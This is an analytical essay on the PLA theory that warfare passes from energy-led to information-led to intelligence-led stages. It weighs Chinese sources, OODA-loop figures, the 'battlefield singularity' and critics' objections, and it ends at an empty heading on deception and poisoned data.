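# The Chinese military theory that warfare moves from energy to information to intelligence

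## The three stages and where the idea comes from

Chinese military writers commonly divide the history of war into ages according to the factor that does most to decide who wins. For most of history, they say, that factor was energy, meaning the force an army could deliver with muscle, gunpowder, engines and explosives. In the late twentieth century it became information, as armies acquired sensors, networks and guided weapons, and next it will be machine intelligence. They summarize the three stages as 能量主导, 信息主导, 智能主导 ("energy leads, information leads, intelligence leads"), and their slogan for the last is 以智驭能 ("using intelligence to steer energy"). This scheme underlies the concept of intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expects artificial intelligence (AI) to shape perception, decision and action.

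The idea of stages is still used. Zhang Xicheng (2026) wrote in the official newspaper *PLA Daily* that war never evolves at an even pace, that at certain moments a single force pushes it abruptly into a new dimension, and that today that force is intelligentization. The article is titled *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the track of intelligentization").

### The forms of war

The Chinese term for one of these historical stages is 战争形态, "form of war". Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi (2019), in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* ("Designing war well by stressing its main contents"), define it by the technical character of a period's main weapons. They count four forms so far: war with cold weapons (blades and spears), war with hot weapons (firearms), mechanized war and informatized war. Hsieh Yu-lin (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* ("The PLA's understanding of intelligentized war and its lessons"), an article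 for a Taiwanese air force journal, gives the longer list that is now usual in the PLA, with intelligentized war as the fifth generation. The three-stage scheme corresponds to this list as follows.

| Form of war | Characteristic means | Leading factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cold weapons | Swords, spears, cavalry | Energy |
| Hot weapons | Firearms, artillery | Energy |
| Mechanized | Tanks, aircraft, warships | Energy |
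| Informatized | Sensors, networks, precision weapons | Information |
| Intelligentized | AI, autonomous and unmanned systems | Intelligence |

Chinese theorists do not all divide the stages in the same way. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University ties each form of war to the way people produce goods, according to Iida Masafumi's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), a survey of the Chinese debate for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS). Li matches handicraft with cold weapons, machine industry with mechanized war (which for Li includes firearms), the information industry with informatized war, and AI that calculates in place of the human brain with intelligentized war. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering, whom Iida also cites, lists nuclear war alongside mechanized and informatized war, though the usual list omits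 it.

Most of these differences hardly matter to the three-stage scheme, because it puts everything before informatized war under energy. A tank division delivers far more force than a spear, and from much farther away, but on this view both win by delivering force.

### What makes a form of war new

The list rests on a premise that PLA writers take from Friedrich Engels. In his polemic *Anti-Dühring*, Engels wrote that once technical advances are usable for military purposes and armies have put them to use, they immediately and almost forcibly change, even revolutionize, the way of fighting, often against the will of commanders. The *PLA Daily* article *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) ("Grasping the timing and trend of military intelligentization") opens with the full quotation and turns to AI in the next sentence.

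The quotation carries weight in an army that professes Marxism, and it makes intelligentized warfare seem to follow from a law. In a 2018 article that Iida summarises, Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the National Defense University argue that science produces new weapons, which change formations, methods and theories, and that these changes together transform the form of war. In this way, gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, and the steam engine made mechanized war possible.

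PLA writers draw more from Engels's claim than it supports. The claim concerns the way of fighting. It does not imply that the history of war falls into distinct stages, much less that one factor leads in each, so a reader could accept it and still reject the three-part formula.

In the *PLA Daily* of 20 June 2019, Wang, Bai and Yuan offer something closer to a test. They describe a form of war by three elements: the technology of its equipment, the organisation of its forces and how those forces are used in operations. They consider a qualitative change in equipment technology fundamental and decisive, and treat it as the main marker of a new form. Changes in organisation and operations derive from it and serve as auxiliary markers. A new form of war exists when all three elements have changed qualitatively, one after another.

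By this test, intelligentized war had not arrived in 2019. Wang and colleagues saw several generations of war coexisting in the conflicts of the day. They thought war was generally moving towards an advanced stage of informatized war and that its intelligent features were growing clearer. They gave no measure of when a change counts as qualitative, so two observers could apply the test to the same war and disagree.

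The test also doesn't show which factor leads, and that matters more for the three-stage scheme. Firearms easily pass the test because they changed weapons, then regiments, then tactics. Yet in the scheme, energy was the leading factor both before and after firearms. A new form of war therefore need not bring a new leading factor. Even if robots and algorithms transformed the equipment, organisation and operations of every large army, that would not show that intelligence had become the factor that decides who wins.

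### Matter, energy and information

The leading factors, unlike the list of forms, go back to a triad of matter, energy and information, which the PLA's Academy of Military Science set out in its 2013 textbook *战略学* (*The Science of Military Strategy*). *The Science of Military Strategy* calls these the three elements from which an army generates combat power. In its account, from cold weapons through firearms to mechanized war, armies gained combat power mainly by adding matter and energy. Mechanized war was the peak of "war led by matter and energy" (物质、能量主导型战争). Armoured breakthroughs, carrier raids and strategic bombing campaigns all worked by throwing as much lethal matter and energy at the enemy as possible, as violently as possible. Strength was therefore measured by the number of troops, tanks, ships, aircraft and guns.

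Before informatization, matter and energy were the leading elements and information was auxiliary. Informatization put information in control of the other two, though they remained important resources. In the textbook's terms, the flow of information guides the flows of matter and energy, and the chain of information supports the chain of command and controls the chain of strikes.

A new winning mechanism (制胜机理) follows, the PLA's term for how one side brings about the other's defeat. Armies in older wars won by annihilating enemy troops and using up enemy resources. Attrition wears down both sides, though, and a strong country may run out of lives and political will before it runs out of money and equipment. An informatized force instead attacks command centres and information hubs, so that the opposing system stops working while much of the opposing army is still intact. The textbook's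 example is Kosovo in 1999, where Yugoslav ground forces escaped heavy losses but had no way to influence the fighting.

The academy's evidence comes from American campaigns. Guided weapons made up 0.2% of the munitions that US forces used in Vietnam, 8% in the Gulf War, 35% in Kosovo and over 60% in Afghanistan. The time US forces needed to find, fix and strike a target fell from 100 minutes in the Gulf War to 40 in Kosovo and about 10 in Afghanistan and Iraq. These figures show that American forces struck more accurately and sooner, but they are weaker evidence that information decided the wars. The opponents were far weaker states, and the academy's own writers credit the United States with a huge military advantage, so it is hard to separate the effect of better information from that of greater overall strength.

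Nuclear weapons fit awkwardly into a history told in terms of energy. They release more energy than any other weapon, yet the same writers describe how this unlimited destructive power compelled the superpowers to limit their political aims and to fight local wars under the threat of nuclear war. That would support the idea that adding energy no longer brought a military advantage. The textbook, however, treats this restraint as a matter of politics and keeps it apart from the triad.

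### What adding intelligence changes

The academy's 2013 textbook does not yet treat intelligence as a factor in its own right. It describes war as developing along a mechanized dimension, towards weapons with longer range, higher speed and greater power, and along an informatized one, towards weapons that are precise, controllable and intelligent. Intelligence is thus one of the qualities that information technology gives to weapons. The textbook does predict that combat systems will move faster towards intelligentization, that unmanned systems will replace some soldiers, and that a further revolution in the form of war will follow, but it does not name a leading factor for that revolution.

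The three-stage scheme changes the triad in two ways. It drops matter as a separate item, which makes little difference because the textbook already paired matter with energy. It also places intelligence above information instead of under it. This second change is contestable because intelligence is a different sort of thing from the other elements. An army can stockpile fuel and collect data, while intelligence is what a mind or a machine does with the data.

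The usual reason for separating the intelligence stage from the information stage is that the constraint on commanders has shifted from obtaining information to processing it. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in cognition in intelligentized war"), contrast the commander of the past, who guessed at the whole from scraps of information, with one who has far more data than anyone can read. They argue that judgement becomes markedly less accurate once battlefield information exceeds what the human brain can process. Algorithms must then filter and correlate the data within seconds or milliseconds, leaving people to weigh values and make strategic judgements. Zhang and Meng conclude that thinking in war passes from the individual brain to a combination of human and machine. If they are right, a force that cannot process the data it already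 collects would gain little from another sensor.

Some Chinese scholars accept most of this but do not claim that warfare is entering a new age. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), expect AI to produce informatized war based on intelligent units.

The order of leading factors is also less tidy in other PLA writing. In *为新型作战体系画个像* ("A portrait of the new combat system"), an article on the same newspaper page as the 2019 test, Yang Yaohui agrees that different periods had different decisive factors, including physical strength, firepower and mobility. But Yang says that in the information age, firepower, mobility and information take the lead in turn. In Yang's view, the factors merge rather than replace one another, as when the killing power of gunpowder was combined with mechanical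 mobility in the tank. Yang sees such mergers as the source of new combat power, and what Yang calls cognitive power as the latest factor to be added.

### The slogan and its words

The slogan 以智驭能 sums up the last stage. 以 means "by means of", and 智 means intelligence or wisdom. 驭 is an old verb for driving a horse and carriage, and its left half is the character for "horse". 能 is the first character of 能量 (energy), but also of 能力 (ability), so a reader may take it to mean an army's capabilities in general. The slogan is also a play on 智能, the ordinary word for intelligence and the second half of the Chinese term for AI, with 智 driving 能.

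The image of a driver implies that the horses, firepower and mobility, are still needed and that intelligence directs them. The slogan closely follows the 2013 textbook, in which information guides the flows of matter and energy, but gives that guiding role to intelligence.

It is unclear who coined the slogan or the complete three-part formula, or when, but their ingredients are easier to date. The words for "energy leads" and "information leads" both occur in the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, the first in its description of mechanized war and the second in a remark that information leads firepower and so makes it more accurate. The idea of the slogan was in print by 2017, when Wang Li, of a research academy of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, described "controlling mechanized and informatized weaponry through intelligent methods" (Iida's translation) as the way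 to get the most out of operations.

Li Minghai, writing in the *PLA Daily* in January 2019, treated information and intelligence as two features of present-day war rather than as separate stages. In the English version that The Washington Times (2019) printed, Li describes a move from the bloody storming of castles to precise strikes on an enemy's leadership that rely on information, and to fierce "contests in the domain of high intelligence". The passage does not mention energy.

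Translators use "dominance" for two different Chinese terms. One is 主导, the leading role of a factor, such as firepower or information, in deciding a war. The other is 制权, control over an enemy in some domain, which means being able to use the air, the sea or the network and deny it to the other side. In the Second World War energy was the leading factor throughout, for every army, while control of the air passed from one side to the other. The 2013 textbook uses 制权 when it extends the list of things to control from land, sea and air to space and cyberspace. Writers on AI have since added control of intelligence, 制智权. One 2019 title in Iida's notes reads in English "Future Wars Will Be Fought to Capture the Dominance of Intelligence". The Chinese term there, *duozhiquan*, refers to seizing control from an opponent, which an army could try to do whether or not intelligence had become the leading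 factor.

### How much weight each source carries

Chinese writing on the subject ranges from state policy to one officer's opinion, and all of it uses much the same vocabulary. Leaders' speeches and defence white papers carry the most authority because they commit the Party and the state. Textbooks from the Academy of Military Science come next because they present the considered teaching of the PLA's own research institution. The academy's journal, *China Military Science*, ranks below the textbooks, and signed articles in the *PLA Daily* rank lower still, even though it is an official newspaper.

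China's official judgements on the form of war affect how the PLA prepares for it. The 2015 white paper said that war was evolving faster towards informatization, and made "informatized local wars" the basis of military preparation. The 2019 white paper added that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon. Yatsuzuka Masaaki's NIDS commentary of that year, *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligentized Warfare*, identified this as a new official view, and noted that the PLA has long built its strategy on its reading of the current form of war. In *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Burke, Gunness and colleagues similarly take the operational concepts the PLA develops under the Party's strategic guidelines as the best indication of how it would fight, because it has no recent combat to study.

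A signed newspaper article is weaker evidence, and foreign readers often overrate it. The Washington Times presented Li Minghai's article as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI, but it was one academic's account of how future wars are won. The *PLA Daily* also prints disagreement. On the same page as the 2019 test, Hu Jian complained that the PLA had adopted foreign theories uncritically and that some of the resulting ideas failed in training.

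Some parts of the three-stage scheme have more authoritative sources than others. A white paper describes intelligentized warfare as a coming form of war, and an academy textbook describes the shift from energy to information. The arguments quoted here for intelligence as the next leading factor come from signed articles.

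## The case that intelligence now leads

The strongest argument that intelligence now leads is that each factor runs into a limit which the next one removes. Armies add destructive energy until more of it brings no advantage. Information lets them aim that energy, until their sensors deliver more data than people can process. Machine intelligence then does the processing. This argument gives a reason for the order of the stages, which a list of historical ages does not. It is a reconstruction from PLA writers who each argue for part of it.

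### The chain of limits

The step from energy to information has the least support in PLA writing. The Academy of Military Science's 2013 textbook discusses nuclear restraint but does not conclude that destructive energy had reached a ceiling, so that conclusion is also a reconstruction. The reasoning is that once two states can destroy each other, a bigger bomb gives neither an advantage, and they must look for one in how they use smaller amounts of force. This is plausible for nuclear arsenals, but it does not show that conventional forces had all the firepower they could use, since a brigade can run short of shells even if its country has a large nuclear arsenal.

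A *PLA Daily* article of 18 March 2021 directly links information to precision, stating that precise strikes on vital targets matured because of the information age and guided weapons. Such a strike has four steps: finding and identifying the target, tracking it, firing, and assessing the effect. It is attractive because a small, sudden attack can defeat or deter an enemy. But someone has to identify each target and assess each result, and this work grows with the number of sensors.

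Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng write in the *PLA Daily* of 12 November 2026 that information technology has connected armies' forces and given them masses of real-time data, but that manual processing has become a bottleneck for the whole system. Their article is titled *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the characteristics of the combat system's evolution towards intelligentization"). In *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the American think tank the Center for a New American Security, Kania (2017) had already found that informatization had created new difficulties for the PLA in processing and using data.

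As a remedy, Sheng and colleagues propose building AI into the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting described by the American colonel John Boyd. They think this is now possible because operations and exercises supply far more training data than before, computers can process battlefield data in real time, and algorithms approach or exceed human performance in recognising images, planning routes and generating plans. Even Jia and Wang, who expect AI to improve informatized war rather than replace it, agree that AI speeds up the loop.

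Weapons also lose time waiting for orders. Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, an article from the Chinese navy's newspaper, point out that valuable targets appear suddenly and may be gone by the time a drone has sent its pictures to a rear headquarters and received an order. A drone with authority to decide for itself could patrol the area and strike a target as soon as it found one. Their example, the American killing of the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, only partly supports this. They describe the MQ-9 drone involved as "semi-intelligent" and note that intelligence from other sources guided it, so the case is a better example of patient surveillance than of a machine deciding to strike.

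Sheng and colleagues also argue that an army facing intelligent weapons needs intelligent weapons of its own, because swarms of unmanned weapons are hard to predict and a combat system that relies on plans made beforehand copes badly with them. If they are right, even an army with enough analysts to process all its data would have to follow a rival that adopted AI.

### A worked example

In an invented example of this chain, a force has 100 rounds an hour and its sensors detect 200 targets an hour. With unguided rounds, it fires at areas, and 5% of the rounds hit something. With guided rounds, 80% hit, but the force fires only at targets it has assessed, one round at each. Its hourly hits are then 80% of the rounds available or of the targets assessed, whichever is smaller.

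| Equipment | Rounds available | Targets assessed | Rounds fired | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided rounds | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 5 |
| Guided rounds, staff assess targets | 100 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Guided rounds, software assesses targets | 100 | 150 | 100 | 80 |
| Guided rounds, software, more ammunition | 200 | 150 | 150 | 120 |

Guidance makes each round 16 times as likely to hit, but the force gets only about three times as many hits because its staff can assess only 20 targets, which leaves 80 rounds unfired. More ammunition or sensors would not help. Software increases the hits fivefold with the same number of rounds, which is what proponents mean when they say that intelligence leads.

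Once the software is in place, however, ammunition becomes the limit. With a faster program that assessed all 200 targets, the force would still score 80 hits, while another 100 rounds would raise the total to 120. If the leading factor is the one whose improvement adds most, energy leads again. Data cannot replace physical ammunition in this example, although Zhang Xicheng calls data a "new type of ammunition" and algorithms the "key to victory".

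A proponent could reply that some hits matter more than others. With 150 assessed targets and 100 rounds, better software could pick out command posts and radars instead of trucks. Eighty well-chosen hits might then paralyse an enemy that 120 random ones would only weaken. This reply fits the PLA's view that modern forces win by disabling the opposing system, but the software would have to judge which targets matter, which is harder than recognising a vehicle. Whether intelligence leads for a whole age would still depend on what armies usually run short of.

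### How the combat system would change

Removing one bottleneck would make AI useful, but not the leading factor. Sheng and colleagues go further and describe three ways they expect AI to change how a combat system works.

They call one of them the move from preset to evolving capability. In the past, they write, a force's abilities were more or less fixed once it formed, and the balance between two sides was largely set before they fought. An intelligentized force keeps improving. It collects data from each engagement, updates its algorithms, tests them in simulation and puts them back into use, "offline" in peacetime and "online" during the war. The longer the war lasts, the more it favours the side that evolves faster.

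The article's best reason to think that intelligence could lead is that, if each engagement makes a force better at the next one, a small advantage in learning may eventually outweigh a larger stock of weapons. Sheng and colleagues offer no case or measurement to show that this happens. A long war also uses up ammunition, and a side that learns faster may run out before its advantage is large enough to matter.

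Another change is from central control to empowerment by rules. In a traditional command structure, reports go up and orders come down one level at a time, which is too slow for intelligentized war. Sheng and colleagues want commanders to do more of their work beforehand, by writing common rules of engagement, limits of authority and principles of coordination. Large numbers of "micro decision centres" could then sense, judge and act in parallel within those rules. The force would react faster and survive the loss of a headquarters more easily. The proposal is in tension with the claim that no preset advantage lasts, because the centres act on rules that people have set in advance.

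The remaining change is from human control to what the article calls human-machine symbiosis. Machines take on surveillance, data processing and dangerous missions, while people concentrate on strategic judgement, risk and ethical choices. People gradually move from being "in the loop", where they approve actions at each level, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. They may end up "outside the loop", with the system adapting by itself. Sheng and colleagues still expect people to design the rules and make the final decisions, and think that more intelligent systems will require more of people, especially in emergencies.

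These changes would come in phases:

- **Empowerment (赋能增效).** An army adds AI to particular tasks and leaves its overall structure alone. It gains efficiency in places, gathers operating data and learns how far to trust the machines, until the old structure holds back further gains.
- **Restructuring (体系重构).** Once the use of AI passes a critical point, it turns from an optional extra into a necessity. Command becomes flatter, units combine forces from several domains, and some systems act with partial autonomy.
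- **Autonomous evolution (自主演进).** The combat system senses, decides, coordinates and improves by itself. People have to constrain and supervise it more closely as algorithms take on a larger role.

Sheng and colleagues give no dates for the sequence and do not say how an observer would recognise the critical point. The empowerment phase is the easiest to relate to the present. Zhang Xicheng complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan and command by old habits, applying the thinking of mechanized war to intelligent platforms. Zhang also warns that without connected data and trained people, even advanced devices remain scattered "technological ornaments". By this account, an army could buy a great deal of AI and still be in the first phase.

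### How commanders would think

In their article of 24 November 2026, Zhang and Meng apply their point about overload to the commander's own work. They describe software that scores each intelligence report for reliability and timeliness, discards the noise and ranks what remains.

The reasoning also changes, from experienced officers looking for simple chains of cause and effect to algorithms searching large datasets for correlations that people would miss. Zhang and Meng describe this as extending from what a commander can "see and understand" to what a machine can "calculate".

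Zhang and Meng also lower the standard for a good decision. In earlier wars, they argue, a commander had few enough variables to pick the best of several plans. In intelligentized war, the best plan may change while the staff are still looking for it. They argue that the commander should instead have software list the possible plans and estimate the odds and downsides of each, then choose the most adaptable. Commanders should also judge the enemy's intentions by probability. One who thinks an attack from the north is twice as likely as one from the south, for example, would put more forces in the north but keep some in the south. Zhang and Meng think the side that estimates probabilities more accurately and uses them more calmly will hold the initiative.

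Experience would no longer belong mainly to individuals. The system would draw on a database of past wars and exercises, and a commander could enter an initial intuition and receive a plan that contradicted it. Zhang and Meng conclude that the advantage shifts from the side with more experienced commanders to the side with the better cognitive system.

This case for AI is more modest than it first appears, because the machine needs only to produce a reasonable answer in time, not the best one. It depends on a division of labour that is hard to maintain. Zhang and Meng assign qualitative judgement to people and quantitative work to machines, but choosing which reports a commander sees is itself a qualitative judgement, even when software does it. Their argument also assumes that a battlefield will supply plenty of usable data, which sceptics dispute.

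### Control of intelligence and the cognitive domain

If processing and judgement decide wars, each side will try to protect its own and disrupt the enemy's. PLA writers call success in this contest "control of intelligence" (制智权). In *打造未来作战优势链路* ("Building the superior combat chains of the future"), Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020) describe it as the key support for joint operations and say it is built from data, computing power and algorithms. Data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors provide a common picture of the battlefield. Computing power is used to combine and interpret the data, and algorithms turn the result into plans and targets.

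Li Wei and Zhao write that informatized war has the "human in the loop", while intelligentized war has "data in the loop" and begins as a contest for control of the data. The aim is to complete one's own OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) so efficiently that the enemy keeps observing and orienting without ever reaching a decision. They add that intelligentized operations still depend on flows of energy as well as data, and that the advantage must finally show in what the weapons do.

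Not everyone who uses the term "control of intelligence" assigns it to a new, third stage of warfare. A *PLA Daily* article of 28 April 2020 says that control of the sea, air and land dominated mechanized war, and that control of information, cognition and intelligence will dominate informatized war. The article holds that whoever controls intelligence controls the battlefield, but it places intelligence in the same age as information.

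The same article holds that a side which controls the enemy's cognitive domain (认知领域) can win without fighting. The cognitive domain is the mind, treated as a battlefield alongside land, sea, air and space. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu (2021), in *警惕智能化作战新挑战* ("Beware the new challenges of intelligentized operations"), say this contest includes disrupting enemy command decisions and influencing troops' morale and public opinion. They expect it to grow from a struggle between people into one between people and machines, and between the two sides' machines. They also predict attacks on the machines' decision-making, such as feeding them deceptive data.

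In *New Tech, New Concepts*, a commentary for the American site War on the Rocks, Takagi considers control of the enemy's will the core of the concept. Takagi describes a scenario by Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who wrote about intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. In the scenario, tiny unmanned devices, perhaps disguised as small animals, enter the rooms of presidents, legislators and commanders and threaten them or their families until they give in, while disinformation prepares the public to accept the change of policy. Takagi says this is not an official operational plan.

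According to Takagi, Chinese theorists hold that information technology has reached its limits and that war will therefore move into the cognitive domain. This argument is different from the chain of limits. Software that sorts targets faster is not evidence that threats or propaganda can break a government's will, so the case for AI in targeting does not support Pang's scenario. Takagi sees an unpromising precedent in the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet, who predicted in the 1920s that citizens under bombardment would force their governments to make peace. Takagi argues that no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing.

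### The battlefield singularity

If human processing is the bottleneck, even faster combat could leave people unable to take part in combat decisions. Kania reports that some PLA thinkers call this point a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), and traces the idea to an article that Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published in March 2016. The word often refers to machines surpassing human intelligence in general, but here it means only that the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat.

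AI reduces the time needed to make decisions, which speeds up operations until a commander who approves every action becomes the main source of delay. Commanders then keep the final authority but stop taking part in each decision, and machines do most of the fighting. Each side has a reason to stop requiring human approval for every action, because requiring it would make that side slower than an opponent that did not.

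Chen's article appeared the same month AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania describes the match as a turning point for PLA strategists and quotes a 2017 commentary that likens the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But AlphaGo's victory is better evidence for the quality of machine decisions than for a singularity, because Go players take turns and thinking faster does not let a player move more often.

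For some tasks, the singularity already comes close to describing ordinary practice. Kania notes that air defence and ship-borne missile defence are highly automated, and an incoming missile leaves people little time to decide. The claim is much weaker for whole campaigns. If a brigade needs two days to reach the front, making a decision in one second instead of one hour saves almost no time overall. PLA writers differ on how far automation will go. Iida finds that they expect joint decisions by officers and AI to become the norm, with each making up for the other's weaknesses, while Sheng and colleagues allow that people may eventually have no part in the decisions.

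### Has the OODA loop shrunk?

The singularity depends on war getting faster. Li Shihua and colleagues offer figures for this and use them to argue that a "window of advantage" in joint operations is becoming harder to catch and that war is entering an age of instant kills. They give no source for the figures and do not say where their OODA loop starts and ends. The academy's 2013 textbook covers four of the same wars, which allows a partial check.

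| War | OODA loop (Li Shihua and colleagues) | Time to find, fix and strike a target (2013 textbook) |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days | 100 minutes |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours | 40 minutes |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Near real time | No figure |

The two series agree only on Iraq. For the Gulf War they differ by a factor of more than 40, so they probably measure different things. Three days could be the time needed to plan, order and fly a round of air strikes, while 100 minutes looks like the time needed to pursue a single target. If the 2021 series begins with the planning of a campaign and ends with single engagements, much of its decline comes from the change in what it measures.

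The 2020 entry, which refers to drones that both find and strike targets, raises the same problem more clearly. A *PLA Daily* article of 21 July 2021 describes how Azerbaijan used such drones, along with reconnaissance and suicide drones, against Armenian air defences and ground troops. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile can shoot very soon after it sees a target, but that interval is not the time an army takes to observe, decide and act. The United States had already flown armed Predator drones over Afghanistan in 2001, and the series gives 19 minutes for that war.

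Even if the figures were comparable, they would be better evidence for the information stage than for the intelligence stage. The loop shortened from three days (4,320 minutes) to 10 minutes by 2003, so more than 99% of the fall came about a decade before the advances in deep learning that underlie modern AI. The largest drop, by a factor of 24, came between 1991 and 1999. Sensors, data links and guided weapons are a more likely cause than AI. In 2017, a Chinese defence-industry expert whom Kania cites divided the history in much the same way, placing the war of that time in "OODA 2.0", in which machines gather and analyse information, and the AI-enabled "OODA 3.0" in the future.

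Proponents could still use the early fall in times to support their case. If networks had cut the time for sending data almost to nothing, the ten minutes that remained in 2003 might have been mostly human deliberation, which AI could shorten. Testing this would require dividing the ten minutes into detection, transmission, decision and weapon flight. The enemy's time also matters, because Boyd's cycle gives an advantage only to the side that completes it first, but Li Shihua and colleagues give only one time for each war.

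## The objections and the evidence from recent wars

Many of the objections to the three-stage scheme come from Chinese writers who expect AI to matter a great deal in war but doubt that it begins a new age or that better machines will decide who wins.

### A new stage or a better version of the old one

Jia and Wang argue in detail that AI extends informatized warfare. They examine how AI affects an informatized force's units, the structure that connects them and the process of fighting.

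At the unit level, AI makes capable weapons quicker to produce and replace. The American F-22 fighter entered service about 15 years after its prototype first flew, and training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million. An army can copy a trained program into every new drone. ALPHA, a program that beat an experienced pilot in simulated air combat in 2016, ran on a $35 computer.

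Jia and Wang care about cheap units because of Lanchester's square law, a model of combat in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. A force's strength is *qN*², where *q* is each unit's effectiveness and *N* is the number of units, so doubling the number of units quadruples strength, while doubling their effectiveness only doubles it. In this model, AI helps most by letting an army field more machines, which is the kind of advantage the scheme assigns to the energy stage.

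Older armies were structured like a tree, branching out from a command centre. Informatized armies form a network, but losing key nodes such as airbases, aircraft carriers and early-warning aircraft can disable all of it. A drone swarm depends less on any one drone, because the others can take over its tasks. AI shortens the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) most at the decision step, where a human pilot lags behind the aircraft's sensors.

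Jia and Wang conclude that AI is an "enabler" (赋能器) of the informatized system, and they call the result "informatization plus specialized intelligence". They treat AI as a subset of information technology, whereas they think gunpowder, machines, integrated circuits and computers each revolutionized a whole class of technology. Swarms are also limited by distance and energy. A great power will still need carriers, airfields and large, high-powered radars, which will be no easier to protect.

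Their three levels closely resemble the three elements of the 2019 test for a new form of war: equipment, organisation and operations. They find change at every level but no new form of war, because the changes stop short of the strategic level. The dispute is therefore about how deep a change must go to count as qualitative, which the test does not specify. Wang Ke and colleagues, who proposed the test, were also cautious, describing war as moving towards an advanced stage of informatization.

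The military commentator Zhang Junshe told the *Global Times* in March 2026 that mechanized, informatized and intelligentized features coexist in today's wars. Zhang advised the PLA to take mechanization as its foundation, informatization as its leading element (主导) and intelligentization as its direction. This is advice on building an army rather than a theory of history, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence already leads.

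Proponents can reply that every stage keeps the tools of earlier ones. Guo Yiheng, on the same newspaper page as the 2019 test, notes that information-led operations still use mechanized platforms and that direct fire is still the main way to destroy targets. Informatized war is nevertheless considered a separate stage from mechanized war, so the continued use of carriers and radars does not rule out a third stage.

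Proponents can also argue that AI has advanced since 2020, when Jia and Wang described it as suited to tasks with clear boundaries and rules, such as board games and image recognition. General-purpose models now go well beyond such tasks, so "specialized intelligence" is no longer a good description. Jia and Wang allowed for this, warning that AI does not develop in a straight line and that a breakthrough could have revolutionary effects. These advances do not affect their point about distance and energy, which does not depend on how capable the software is.

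### Whether intelligence is separate from information

If AI is a kind of information technology, the third stage may have no factor of its own, because intelligence would be information processing.

Information theory limits what processing can add. Let *X* be the enemy's true position, *Y* the sensors' record of it, and *Z* whatever a program calculates from *Y* alone. The data processing inequality then states that

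I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Even a perfect program cannot recover what the sensors missed. Jia and Wang make the same point without the mathematics: if a sensor picks up no signal, more processing power is useless. Their example is a hypersonic weapon that flies too low, reflects too little radar energy and gives off too little heat for American sensors to detect.

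The best reply comes from games like chess. Both players see the whole board, yet the stronger player usually wins, so something other than data must make the difference. Jia and Wang quote a standard definition that draws the same distinction. It describes an intelligent agent as a function that maps what the agent has perceived to an action, so two agents can perceive the same things and act differently.

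PLA writers make a military version of this reply. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a study of Chinese and Russian debates, reports the Chinese view that information superiority is still the basis of intelligentized war but is no longer enough. In this view, a force must also act on its information faster than the enemy and disrupt the enemy's thinking. Yang distinguishes "information power" from "cognitive power", which comes from combining human judgement in emergencies with the speed and accuracy of machines.

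The reply shows that having data is different from being able to use them. But this was also true for generals with paper maps, so it does not make intelligence a new factor. The phrase "no longer sufficient" also suggests that information alone was once enough, which is hard to believe of any war. To establish a third stage, proponents must also show, with evidence from wars or realistic exercises, that differences in machine processing now matter more than differences in weapons and sensors.

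### People and organisation

Other critics accept that machines process information better but deny that this decides wars. One is Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly associated with the PLA's Academy of Armored Forces Engineering. According to *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a briefing from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, Wang accepts that collaboration between people and machines makes fighting more efficient. But Wang argues that winning takes initiative, thought and creativity, which people possess to an advanced degree.

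The *PLA Daily* has run similar arguments in recent months. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), from 1 October 2026, argues that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat power. It gives the examples of muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons, which changed war only because armies also changed their organisation, tactics and command. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How command competence can meet the challenge of algorithms"), from 3 December, says that algorithms are better at calculation and pattern recognition, but that understanding complex situations, making value judgements and taking final responsibility should be left to people.

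Hu Jian, who had long worked on PLA exercises, describes brigade exercises in which an attacking "red" force kept failing to find a way into the mobile defences of its "blue" opponent. Blue soldiers told Hu that they could win even if they lost their brigade command post, because battalions and smaller units did most of the fighting and had agreed in advance how to support one another. Hu concludes that a theory that works for a whole campaign may fail in a tactical fight. The soldiers' account also counts against the information-stage idea that an army collapses once it loses its command centres.

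Proponents can fall back on the passage from Engels. On this view, organisation matters but follows technology, as it does in the 2019 test.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since technology may well determine how all armies eventually fight, while organisation determines which of them wins in the meantime. In 1940 France and Britain had about as many tanks as Germany, and theirs were often better armoured, but they lost to an army that organised its tanks better. The objection is serious because the scheme defines its leading factor as whatever most decides the outcome. A proponent could still count human creativity as intelligence, since 智 also means wisdom. But then intelligence would have been important in every age, and the third stage would lose what is supposed to make it new.

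### Deception, jamming and poisoned data

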